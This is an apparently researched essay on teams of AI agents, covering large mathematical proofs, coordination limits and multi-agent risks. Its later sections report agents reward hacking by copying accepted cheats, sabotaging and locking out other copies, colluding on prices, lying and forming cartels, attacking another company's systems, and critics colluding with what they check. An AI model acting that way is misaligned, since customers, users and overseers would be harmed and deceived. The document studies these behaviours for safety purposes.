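2n_c/n, plus 1 for a player who keeps the unit

Everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a player who contributes a unit gets only 2/n back from it, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the unit, whatever the others do, and this advantage grows with group size.

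Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that had one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. After each set of games, every user compared results with a randomly chosen user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(their score − own score)))

Scores ran from 0 to 1, so a user whose score was 0.1 lower than the other's would switch 52.5% of the time, barely more than if their scores were equal. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes. The table gives the averages at the end, with total earnings scaled from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

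| Game | Groups of 4: collective attitude | Groups of 4: total earnings | Groups of 64: collective attitude | Groups of 64: total earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster, which requires half the group to contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish strategies took over and nearly everyone ended up poorer. Small groups did better partly because chance sometimes put only cooperative agents together. If half the population has a collective attitude, this happens in about one in 16 random groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64. These fully cooperative groups earn a lot, which gives other agents a reason to copy them.

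Whether copying successful members helps a population depends on how those members succeed. The hunters who copied a successful kayaker got better kayaks because his success came from his own skill and equipment. In the shared-pot game, however, the highest earner in any group is someone who lets the others contribute to the pot.

The simulation left out much of what sustains cooperation among people. The agents were anonymous, couldn't talk and saw only how many others had cooperated, so none of them could build a reputation or punish a free rider. Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of risk, not a forecast. The exact outcomes depended on how strongly users favored high scores, but the risk was greater in larger groups regardless.

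### Are large numbers enough?

Some simulated agent societies look much more sociable. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues simulated a town of 25 language-model agents that developed coherent and lasting social patterns. *Project Sid* (2024) extended the idea to hundreds of agents over longer periods. But Li and colleagues (*Superminds Test*) point out that neither study measured whether the agents achieved anything together that they could not have achieved alone. Agents trained on human writing can be expected to imitate social life, so lifelike behavior is weak evidence that they are accumulating knowledge.

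Li and colleagues looked for such a gain on Moltbook, a social network with more than two million agents. The researchers created accounts that looked like ordinary agents, posted problems and recorded how the other agents responded. The test has three tiers, and each depends on the abilities tested in the tier below.

| Tier | What the researchers posted | Posts without a comment from other agents | What the comments achieved |
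| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 very hard exam questions | 98.4% | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Combining information | 103 school mathematics problems, with the necessary facts spread over several comments | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments solved the problem |
| Basic interaction | 50 counting games in which agents had to post the next number | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the count correctly |

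On the exam questions, the discussions as a whole were right 0.14% of the time, and at least one comment was right 0.19% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion added nothing. But these percentages amount to three and four questions, and counting a question as solved if any comment is right is the perfect-router standard, which is hard for a discussion to beat. The comparison with single models is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that many of these agents ran on, got 15.7% of the questions right on its own. On the 35 questions that received comments, it got 20.0% right, while the discussions got 8.6% right.

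The comments didn't help other models much either. Li and colleagues removed explicit answers from the discussions and gave the rest to nine models as background reading. Three then did better on the 35 questions, five did worse and one scored the same.

The school mathematics problems suggest that ability wasn't the main obstacle. Most agents never replied, but 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution were right, and the agents who wrote them had to combine facts from several other comments.

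Li and colleagues also examined ordinary activity on the platform, in case agents had ignored the researchers' posts because they were unusually dull. Popular posts drew replies from up to about ten agents, but the average conversation below them was only about 1.5 replies deep. In the human model, the population is the people who learn from one another, and by that measure Moltbook is far smaller than two million. Its agents also had no particular reason to answer, since nobody had given them a common task or rewarded them for helping. The four models in POLIS gained more from each other because the system made them read and check every solution.

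## What do hundreds or thousands of agents add?

The agents on Moltbook had no common task, but companies have given very large teams of agents a single task. Some have produced remarkable results, including the solution of a mathematical problem that had been open for about 90 years. It is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because these teams also had new models, a great deal of computation and help from people.

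### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side lists what causes it. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

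In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. The official problem statement has four versions. Versions A and B ask for a proof that flows stay smooth when there is no outside force. Versions C and D ask for a flow that breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

In September 2026, OpenAI proved C and D with a model that it had not released. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

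1. On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Separate groups looked for a proof and for a disproof.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier problem, the Euler equations with no outside force. After about 50 hours they proved that a singularity can form.
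3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts.
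5. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The outside force is important to the proof because one can choose almost any flow and solve the equation for the force f that would produce it. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f stays smooth. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks. Several terms in the equation grow without limit, but they cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

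### Earlier work and the dispute over credit

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing this approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a flow with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed wasn't smooth. According to Quanta, OpenAI's effort and a rival one both relied heavily on their work.

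The rivals were Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to find a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force, and announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had started its effort after hearing a rumor about them. Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's work with its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its publication, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also acknowledges that they were first to the result on the Euler equations with a force.

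Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the dispute as being about whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. The dispute also affects how much credit the 10,000 agents deserve, because a hint about which approach will work could save an enormous amount of search. Even the rumor suggested to OpenAI that famous problems were now solvable.

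The proof satisfies the Clay Institute's wording, though OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. Many mathematicians care more about the version of the problem without an outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett) reports that three mathematicians proved within two weeks that OpenAI's method can't work without a contrived force. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu published a readable, Lean-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations without a force. According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), they had "heavy AI assistance". Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes without a force. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as of November 21, they had not released a numerical calculation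 the argument depends on.

### What did the 10,000 agents contribute?

Using many agents certainly saved time. If 10,000 agents had all worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. The true figure is probably lower, since some agents joined late, but no developer would wait even ten years for one agent to finish.

Having so many agents also let OpenAI pursue several approaches at once, including attempts to prove opposite answers. Groups of agents worked separately and then received one another's best ideas, much like the partly connected groups that did best in Derex and Boyd's experiment. But OpenAI's staff, not the agents, carried the ideas between groups, a role the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared to that of "a bumble bee" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

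Within groups, the agents sent few messages relative to how much they wrote. They produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens.

There was no comparison run with 1,000 agents, or with one agent allowed the same number of tokens. OpenAI also changed the model during the work, supplied the Euler solution and chose which ideas to pass on. The Euler result makes it even harder to credit the number of agents, because a team a hundredth of the size solved a problem that mathematicians had also failed to solve, and its solution used no outside force.

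The agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reports only the Euler solution from that work. Quanta Magazine puts the cost of the Navier–Stokes work at several million dollars, so few organisations could afford many such attempts.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic has run large teams of agents on the same problem twice, which allows a rough comparison. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. The agents had to write a proof in Lean, which requires every step, including the many earlier results that Wiles could cite. They knew the theorem was true and roughly how the argument went, so this work depended less on new ideas than the Navier–Stokes problem did. Even so, people had expected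 it to take years.

Anthropic reports that the agents had some success in early attempts but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores the project as a graph. Each point is a mathematical statement, linked to the smaller statements that its proof depends on. An agent could split a statement into parts, look up which parts were ready for work, or search in plain English for a result that another agent had already proved. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory, also says that early attempts without the platform failed.

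The graph lets agents work at the same time on steps that look sequential. Suppose theorem C depends on B, and B depends on A. Once the agents have written all three statements precisely, one can prove C by assuming B while another proves B by assuming A. Lean then checks that the proofs fit together.

If B is false, however, the work on C may be wasted, so agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. They caught several false statements this way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives other examples of useful criticism. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's planned proof relied on a false claim, and the second agent checked the objection and dropped the plan. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma another agent had expected to take days depended on one of the hardest theorems in the project.

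With this arrangement, dozens of agents finished in 11 days. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes told the agents what to work on next.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents and no Prove2Me. One agent, the lead, was told to divide the problem and assign the parts. The other 999 were helpers, told to expect work from the lead and to ask when a task was unclear. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because teams of about 100 had often exhausted the memory, disk or processors of a shared one.

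The agents coordinated through a shared SQL database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Such a database can handle simultaneous requests, so if two helpers try to claim the same lemma at once, it can assign the lemma to one and reject the other's claim. The agents kept their proofs in a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked each one. The lead also received 19 automated messages with the time left and encouragement to keep going.

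| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, with occasional direction from people | Database, one lead and 999 helpers |

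The second team was about nine times as fast, but its size doesn't explain all of the speedup. It also ran on a newer model and received 47 lemmas that the first team had proved, a one-sentence sketch of the argument, and a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. The first team had to work out most of this plan for itself.

The token counts give a rough idea of how much the extra agents added. The second team needed only a third as many tokens, which would have taken about 88 hours at the first team's pace, so the lower token count accounts for a factor of three in the speedup. The remaining factor of three comes from writing more tokens per hour, about 70 million compared with 23 million. If "dozens" means fewer than a hundred, a team more than ten times as large produced text only three times as fast. Some agents may have been waiting for tasks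 or for Lean to finish checking.

Good organisation also worked on a much smaller scale. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise, in three days, the theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The failed attempts at Fermat's theorem suggest that a team needs a reliable record of who has done what before extra members can help much. The second run suggests that a better model can manage with a simpler record, though the supplied milestones probably also helped.

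### Finding bugs and building games

Anthropic has also compared a coordinated team with agents working alone. The team's 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, with a forum where they could share findings and review one another's reports. A separate agent decided which reported flaws were real and new. The agents working alone each searched an assigned section of the code.

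With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token.

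The team's apparent advantage may therefore come mostly from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well, although they might also have all searched the same places. The team did build its own tools, and its members began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to give teams the advantage eventually. For now, the two methods seem to complement each other. They had only 12 flaws in common, and the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

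Searching for flaws is easy to share among agents, because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also gave teams of 10 to 80 agents a job whose parts depend on one another. They had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Some teams had to organise themselves, some had prescribed roles, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. The games were bad under all three arrangements. They didn't run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn.

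The larger teams had more trouble combining their work. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which others can accept and merge. As teams grew, the agents merged a smaller share of these requests, especially with older models. In one case, 80 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 requests but closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its requests while also doing substantial work on shared files. Even then, smooth coordination didn't produce a good game. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste, and adding more agents with the same taste is unlikely to correct that.

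The work of writing a mathematical proof is much easier to divide among agents than the work of building a game. A Lean statement specifies exactly what another agent has to prove, and the checker rejects anything else. In a game, the combat system may depend on how the map works, the map may change an hour later, and no program can check whether the result is fun. We should therefore be careful about using the Fermat runs to predict how thousands of agents would do in a company or a laboratory.

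### Amdahl's law

As with the 10-hour job described earlier, the steps that have to happen in sequence limit how much time even a perfectly organised team can save. Amdahl's law, from computer science, states this limit for any job of fixed size. If the job takes one agent one unit of time and a fraction p of it can be split among s agents, the team is faster than one agent by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

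If 95% of a job can be split among agents, ten agents need 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of the time one agent needs, which makes them 6.9 times as fast. A thousand agents need 0.05 + 0.00095 = 0.05095 of that time and are 19.6 times as fast as one.

| Agents | Speedup if 50% can be split | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91 |
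| No limit on agents | 2 | 20 | 100 |

If 95% of the job can be divided, going from 100 agents to 1,000 makes the team only 17% faster. Reducing the sequential part from 5% to 1% makes a team of 1,000 more than four times as fast. Better ways of dividing the work, such as Prove2Me's separate statements, can therefore help far more than adding agents.

The law assumes that coordination takes no time, so real teams should do worse. Suppose handling each agent's messages and conflicts adds 0.01% of the original job's length. In the 95% case, ten agents are still 6.8 times as fast as one and a hundred are 14.4 times as fast, but a thousand are only 6.6 times as fast. Beyond about a hundred agents, each new one slows the team down. Frederick Brooks similarly warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

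Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of one to five agents. Each job consisted of 20 small programming tasks, such as parts of a mathematics library. In the most divisible version, 18 tasks were independent, and in the least divisible one, 16 depended on each other. The researchers assigned the tasks in advance, so the agents spent little effort organising themselves.

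Teams saved the most time on the most divisible jobs and almost none on the least divisible ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. For five agents, the law caps the speedup at about 3.6 times when 90% of the work can be split, 1.7 times when 50% can, and 1.2 times when 20% can. On the most divisible jobs, the teams fell significantly short of the limit. The shortfall came mainly from teams running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below the limit.

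When Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own tasks, the agents made conflicting changes, spent time communicating and waited for slow teammates, all familiar problems in computer networks. The experiment supports the basic logic of the law, but five agents are too few to show how fast coordination overhead grows in a team of 1,000.

The law also doesn't predict whether a team will succeed. It applies to jobs like the Fermat formalisation, where agents know what has to be done. Nobody could have said in advance what fraction of the work on the Navier–Stokes problem could be divided, because the agents first had to find an approach that worked.

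### How far could automated research speed up?

A similar limit could affect how quickly AI transforms science. In a common model of an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and discover better algorithms. These let the same chips run more AI researchers, who discover still better algorithms, and so on. The model usually assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion.

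In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) disputes this assumption. Duplicating a factory doubles its output, but duplicating a research team adds nothing if both teams write the same paper. More researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined it, because they would have to find, make and test one improvement before moving on to the next.

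Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds something he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever allows people or agents to divide, coordinate and combine research. Effective research depends on whichever is scarcer:

effective research = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

Suppose a field has the labor of 1,000 researchers and could usefully employ 10,000. If the labor grows tenfold each year while the capacity to use it doubles, after one year the field has 10,000 researchers and room for 20,000. After two years, it has 100,000 researchers but room for only 40,000. From then on, adding researchers has no effect unless the field gets better at dividing its work.

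Trammell distinguishes three cases, assuming that the usual model predicts an explosion:

1. **Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow.** It never becomes the bottleneck, so the usual prediction holds.
2. **It improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than technology as a whole advances.** An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
3. **It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automating research may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

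AI research cannot avoid this problem by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many even to store. Realistic experiments also take time, because each step in a training run depends on earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs in parallel, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each run. A million AI researchers would also still have to avoid duplicating one another's plans and learn from one another's results.

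Trammell also gives reasons to expect large gains. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experimental logs without years of training, so moving from human to AI researchers could bring a big one-time improvement in coordination. Individual AI systems may also become better researchers, which would speed up progress without larger teams. Copies of a model currently share too many biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

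The argument shows that the usual forecasts leave out something important, but we don't know which of the three cases applies. Prove2Me fits the definition of parallelization technology, and it made a large difference within a few weeks. This gives some support to those who expect rapid progress, but formal mathematics is unusually easy to divide among agents. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how fast such technology improves.

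### Speed or intelligence?

The technologist Ramez Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026) that more agents add speed more than intelligence. This seems right when a large team succeeds by making many separate attempts, because a single agent could make the same attempts one after another and be just as likely to succeed. More copies won't help if the model has no chance of finding the key idea.

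One reply is that a large enough difference in speed is a difference in ability. Agents that do a century of work in four days can solve problems that nobody would otherwise have solved. This is close to Genewein and colleagues' view of millions of fast, human-level AIs.

The attempts in these projects also weren't separate. Agents on the Fermat project proved theorems that others had stated, and the successful Navier–Stokes group used insights from other groups. To keep track of billions of tokens of its own work, far more than it could read at once, a lone agent would probably need a database and notes much like the team's. It would then resemble a team whose members work one at a time. The early failures on Fermat's theorem suggest that good organisation can determine whether agents finish a job, as well as how soon.

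These replies show that shared work matters, but not that thousands of agents have to do it at the same time. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Also testing a single agent with the largest team's total token budget and a shared record of its own would help show whether larger teams are more capable or only faster, though the single agent could take a long time to finish.

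## What are the risks when ability lies in the group?

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. If a group can do things that none of its members can, tests of a single agent will understate what people could do with the model.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a case from 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems. The agents shared a message board, where some of them picked up methods that others had found. Anderson thinks the attack might have failed without it. Nobody ran the same test without the board, and the models had weaker safeguards than usual, so we can't tell from this case how much the agents gained from working as a group.

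In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a team of agents and a set of independent agents did about equally well per token when they searched the same code. But a comparison at equal compute is less useful for judging danger than efficiency, because it doesn't measure speed. If a thousand agents can do in a day what would take one agent almost three years, defenders have far less time to respond.

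Developers rarely publish tests of groups of agents. Anderson found only two examples in the reports that accompany new models: some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together, set up as a company plans to use them, for many rounds in a controlled environment, because some failures take time to develop. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with simulations and moving only gradually to tests that could do more harm.

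Even a thorough test covers only one group of agents. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which measures how well agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, reports that these abilities vary depending on which models are paired. If a group can include copies of the same model, twenty models can form 210 pairs and 8,855 teams of four. Testers have to guess which groups people will use.

### How cheating spreads

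A group can also behave worse than its members do alone. Reid and colleagues write that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe group.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, emerges and spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program anyway or by stopping and reporting the problem, or it could cheat by making its program give the wrong answer that the test expected.

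When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read the code that their teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two groups may have differed in other ways, since a problem that tempted one agent probably tempted its teammates too. Another experiment avoids this difficulty, because Vaid decided how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

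| Model | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheat | After seeing one | After seeing three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so agents don't inevitably copy one another's misconduct. But Claude models aren't always more honest than OpenAI's. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

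Rare misconduct becomes a much bigger problem when agents copy each other. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. With 100 agents, it is more than 99.9%. If the system accepts the first instance of cheating, most of the other agents may copy it.

One explanation is that agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. When the instructions stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated without an example to copy. Without that statement, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. But a cheat also shows other agents how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated, so permission can't explain most of those cases.

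Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. When one teammate in six had cheated and the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the code, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the system had already accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label showing whether it was accepted.

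Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

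The cheating didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a separate experiment, agents worked on two problems in one conversation. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

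Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest program could pass. Agents would have less reason to cheat on ordinary work, where honest solutions usually succeed. Still, the results show how copying can harm a group when a check is faulty, much as imitation spread selfish strategies in the shared-pot game.

### Conflict and collusion among copies

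Agents can also come into conflict when each is following its instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model it tested, and each run lasted four hours.

With every model, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

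The newer models were better at resolving conflicts, but not consistently better at avoiding them. Agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating. Anthropic points out that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

Agents may settle a conflict in a way their users don't want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their programs and keep the fastest. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor its own programming language. The losing agents accepted the result, which ended the conflict but meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

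In another experiment, agents cooperated at the expense of customers. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise their own profit. In this kind of market, which economists call Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so slightly undercutting the others can win the whole market. Competition should therefore push prices down towards cost.

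Sellers who meet repeatedly have a reason not to undercut. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of Π in each round. One who undercuts the rest earns almost all of Π once, but nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at cost. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the price high is worth at least as much when

(Π/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π

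which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three sellers need at least a 67% chance of another round, and eight need 87.5%. Sellers can therefore sustain high prices without any explicit agreement, though this becomes harder as their number grows.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct way to communicate, they watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic doesn't compare models on this task, so it is unclear whether newer models collude less.

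Training agents to resist exploitation can make them more aggressive. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic trained it to do business tasks and deal with hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

Copies can also cause trouble without fighting or colluding, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic had agents share a computer system with limited capacity, they all kept sending requests to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

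### Could general intelligence appear in a network?

Most plans for controlling very capable AI assume that a developer will build it as a single system and can test it before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that are not generally intelligent individually. They call this "patchwork AGI". One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigns the work and writes a report. With enough specialists, such a network could do any task that people routinely do.

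They give an economic reason to expect this. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies will use cheaper specialists and routers that choose among them. Shared communication standards then make it easy for agents from different companies to work together. General ability could build up gradually or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator.

Nobody might notice at first, because there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that regularly solve tasks beyond any member, and for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They propose four layers of protection:

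| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market design | Make harmful behavior costly and contain failures | Controlled links to the outside world, deposits that agents lose if they cause harm, automatic pauses |
| Safety of each agent | Keep unreliable agents out | Tests of resistance to manipulation, reliable ways to shut an agent down |
| Monitoring | Notice dangerous changes in the group | Maps of which agents work together, independent human overseers |
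| Regulation | Hold people and companies responsible | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated computing power |

The market would be what *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a sandbox economy, in which agents trade behind a sealed or partly open boundary. Its rules could charge agents for harming others. For example, an agent that adds repetitive text to a shared database makes everyone else's searches worse, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new. Such a fee might have helped in *TerraLingua*, where most notes repeated earlier ones.

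Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge serious difficulties. Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but every connection to it is a possible route for harm. Agents may make too many important decisions for people to check them all. Safer agents may cost more and lose business to careless ones, and whoever controls the market's central systems could abuse them. Many of the proposed measures don't exist yet. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for an agent economy, acknowledges that it can't detect a group of agents that is developing general ability.

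Several layers of protection work well only if they fail in different circumstances. If each of four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous events, only one in 10,000 gets past them all. But if a shared weakness makes all four miss the same 5% of events, at least 500 in 10,000 get through. Monitors that run on the same model as the agents could easily share such a weakness.

The case for patchwork AGI has weakened in one respect. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. By November 2026, the evaluator METR had measured horizons of up to 27 hours. As single models become more capable, they leave fewer gaps for a network to fill. The cost argument still applies, because a cheap specialist may remain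 good enough for many tasks.

Putting agents in contact doesn't seem to be enough to produce general ability, since the two million agents on Moltbook rarely answered one another. For now, the greater risk probably comes from teams that people deliberately assemble, like those that worked on Navier–Stokes and Fermat's theorem. But unplanned groups also deserve attention, because the agents in OpenAI's incident began to coordinate when they were supposed to work separately.

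### Are groups easier to oversee?

Some researchers expect a group of limited agents to be safer than one very powerful model. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems together can do everything a general AI could. Some of these systems would develop new services, so the group could keep improving without any single agent in control.

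In such a system, developers can see which component does what. They can test each part and the whole, limit what a part knows, and have independent systems criticise one another's work. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that a multi-agent system may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because regulators can observe and slow down messages between agents more easily than a process inside one network.

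An obvious objection is that the critics might collude with the systems they are supposed to check. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile, and lists conditions that affect it:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
| --- | --- |
| Few agents | Many agents |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal can ruin it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
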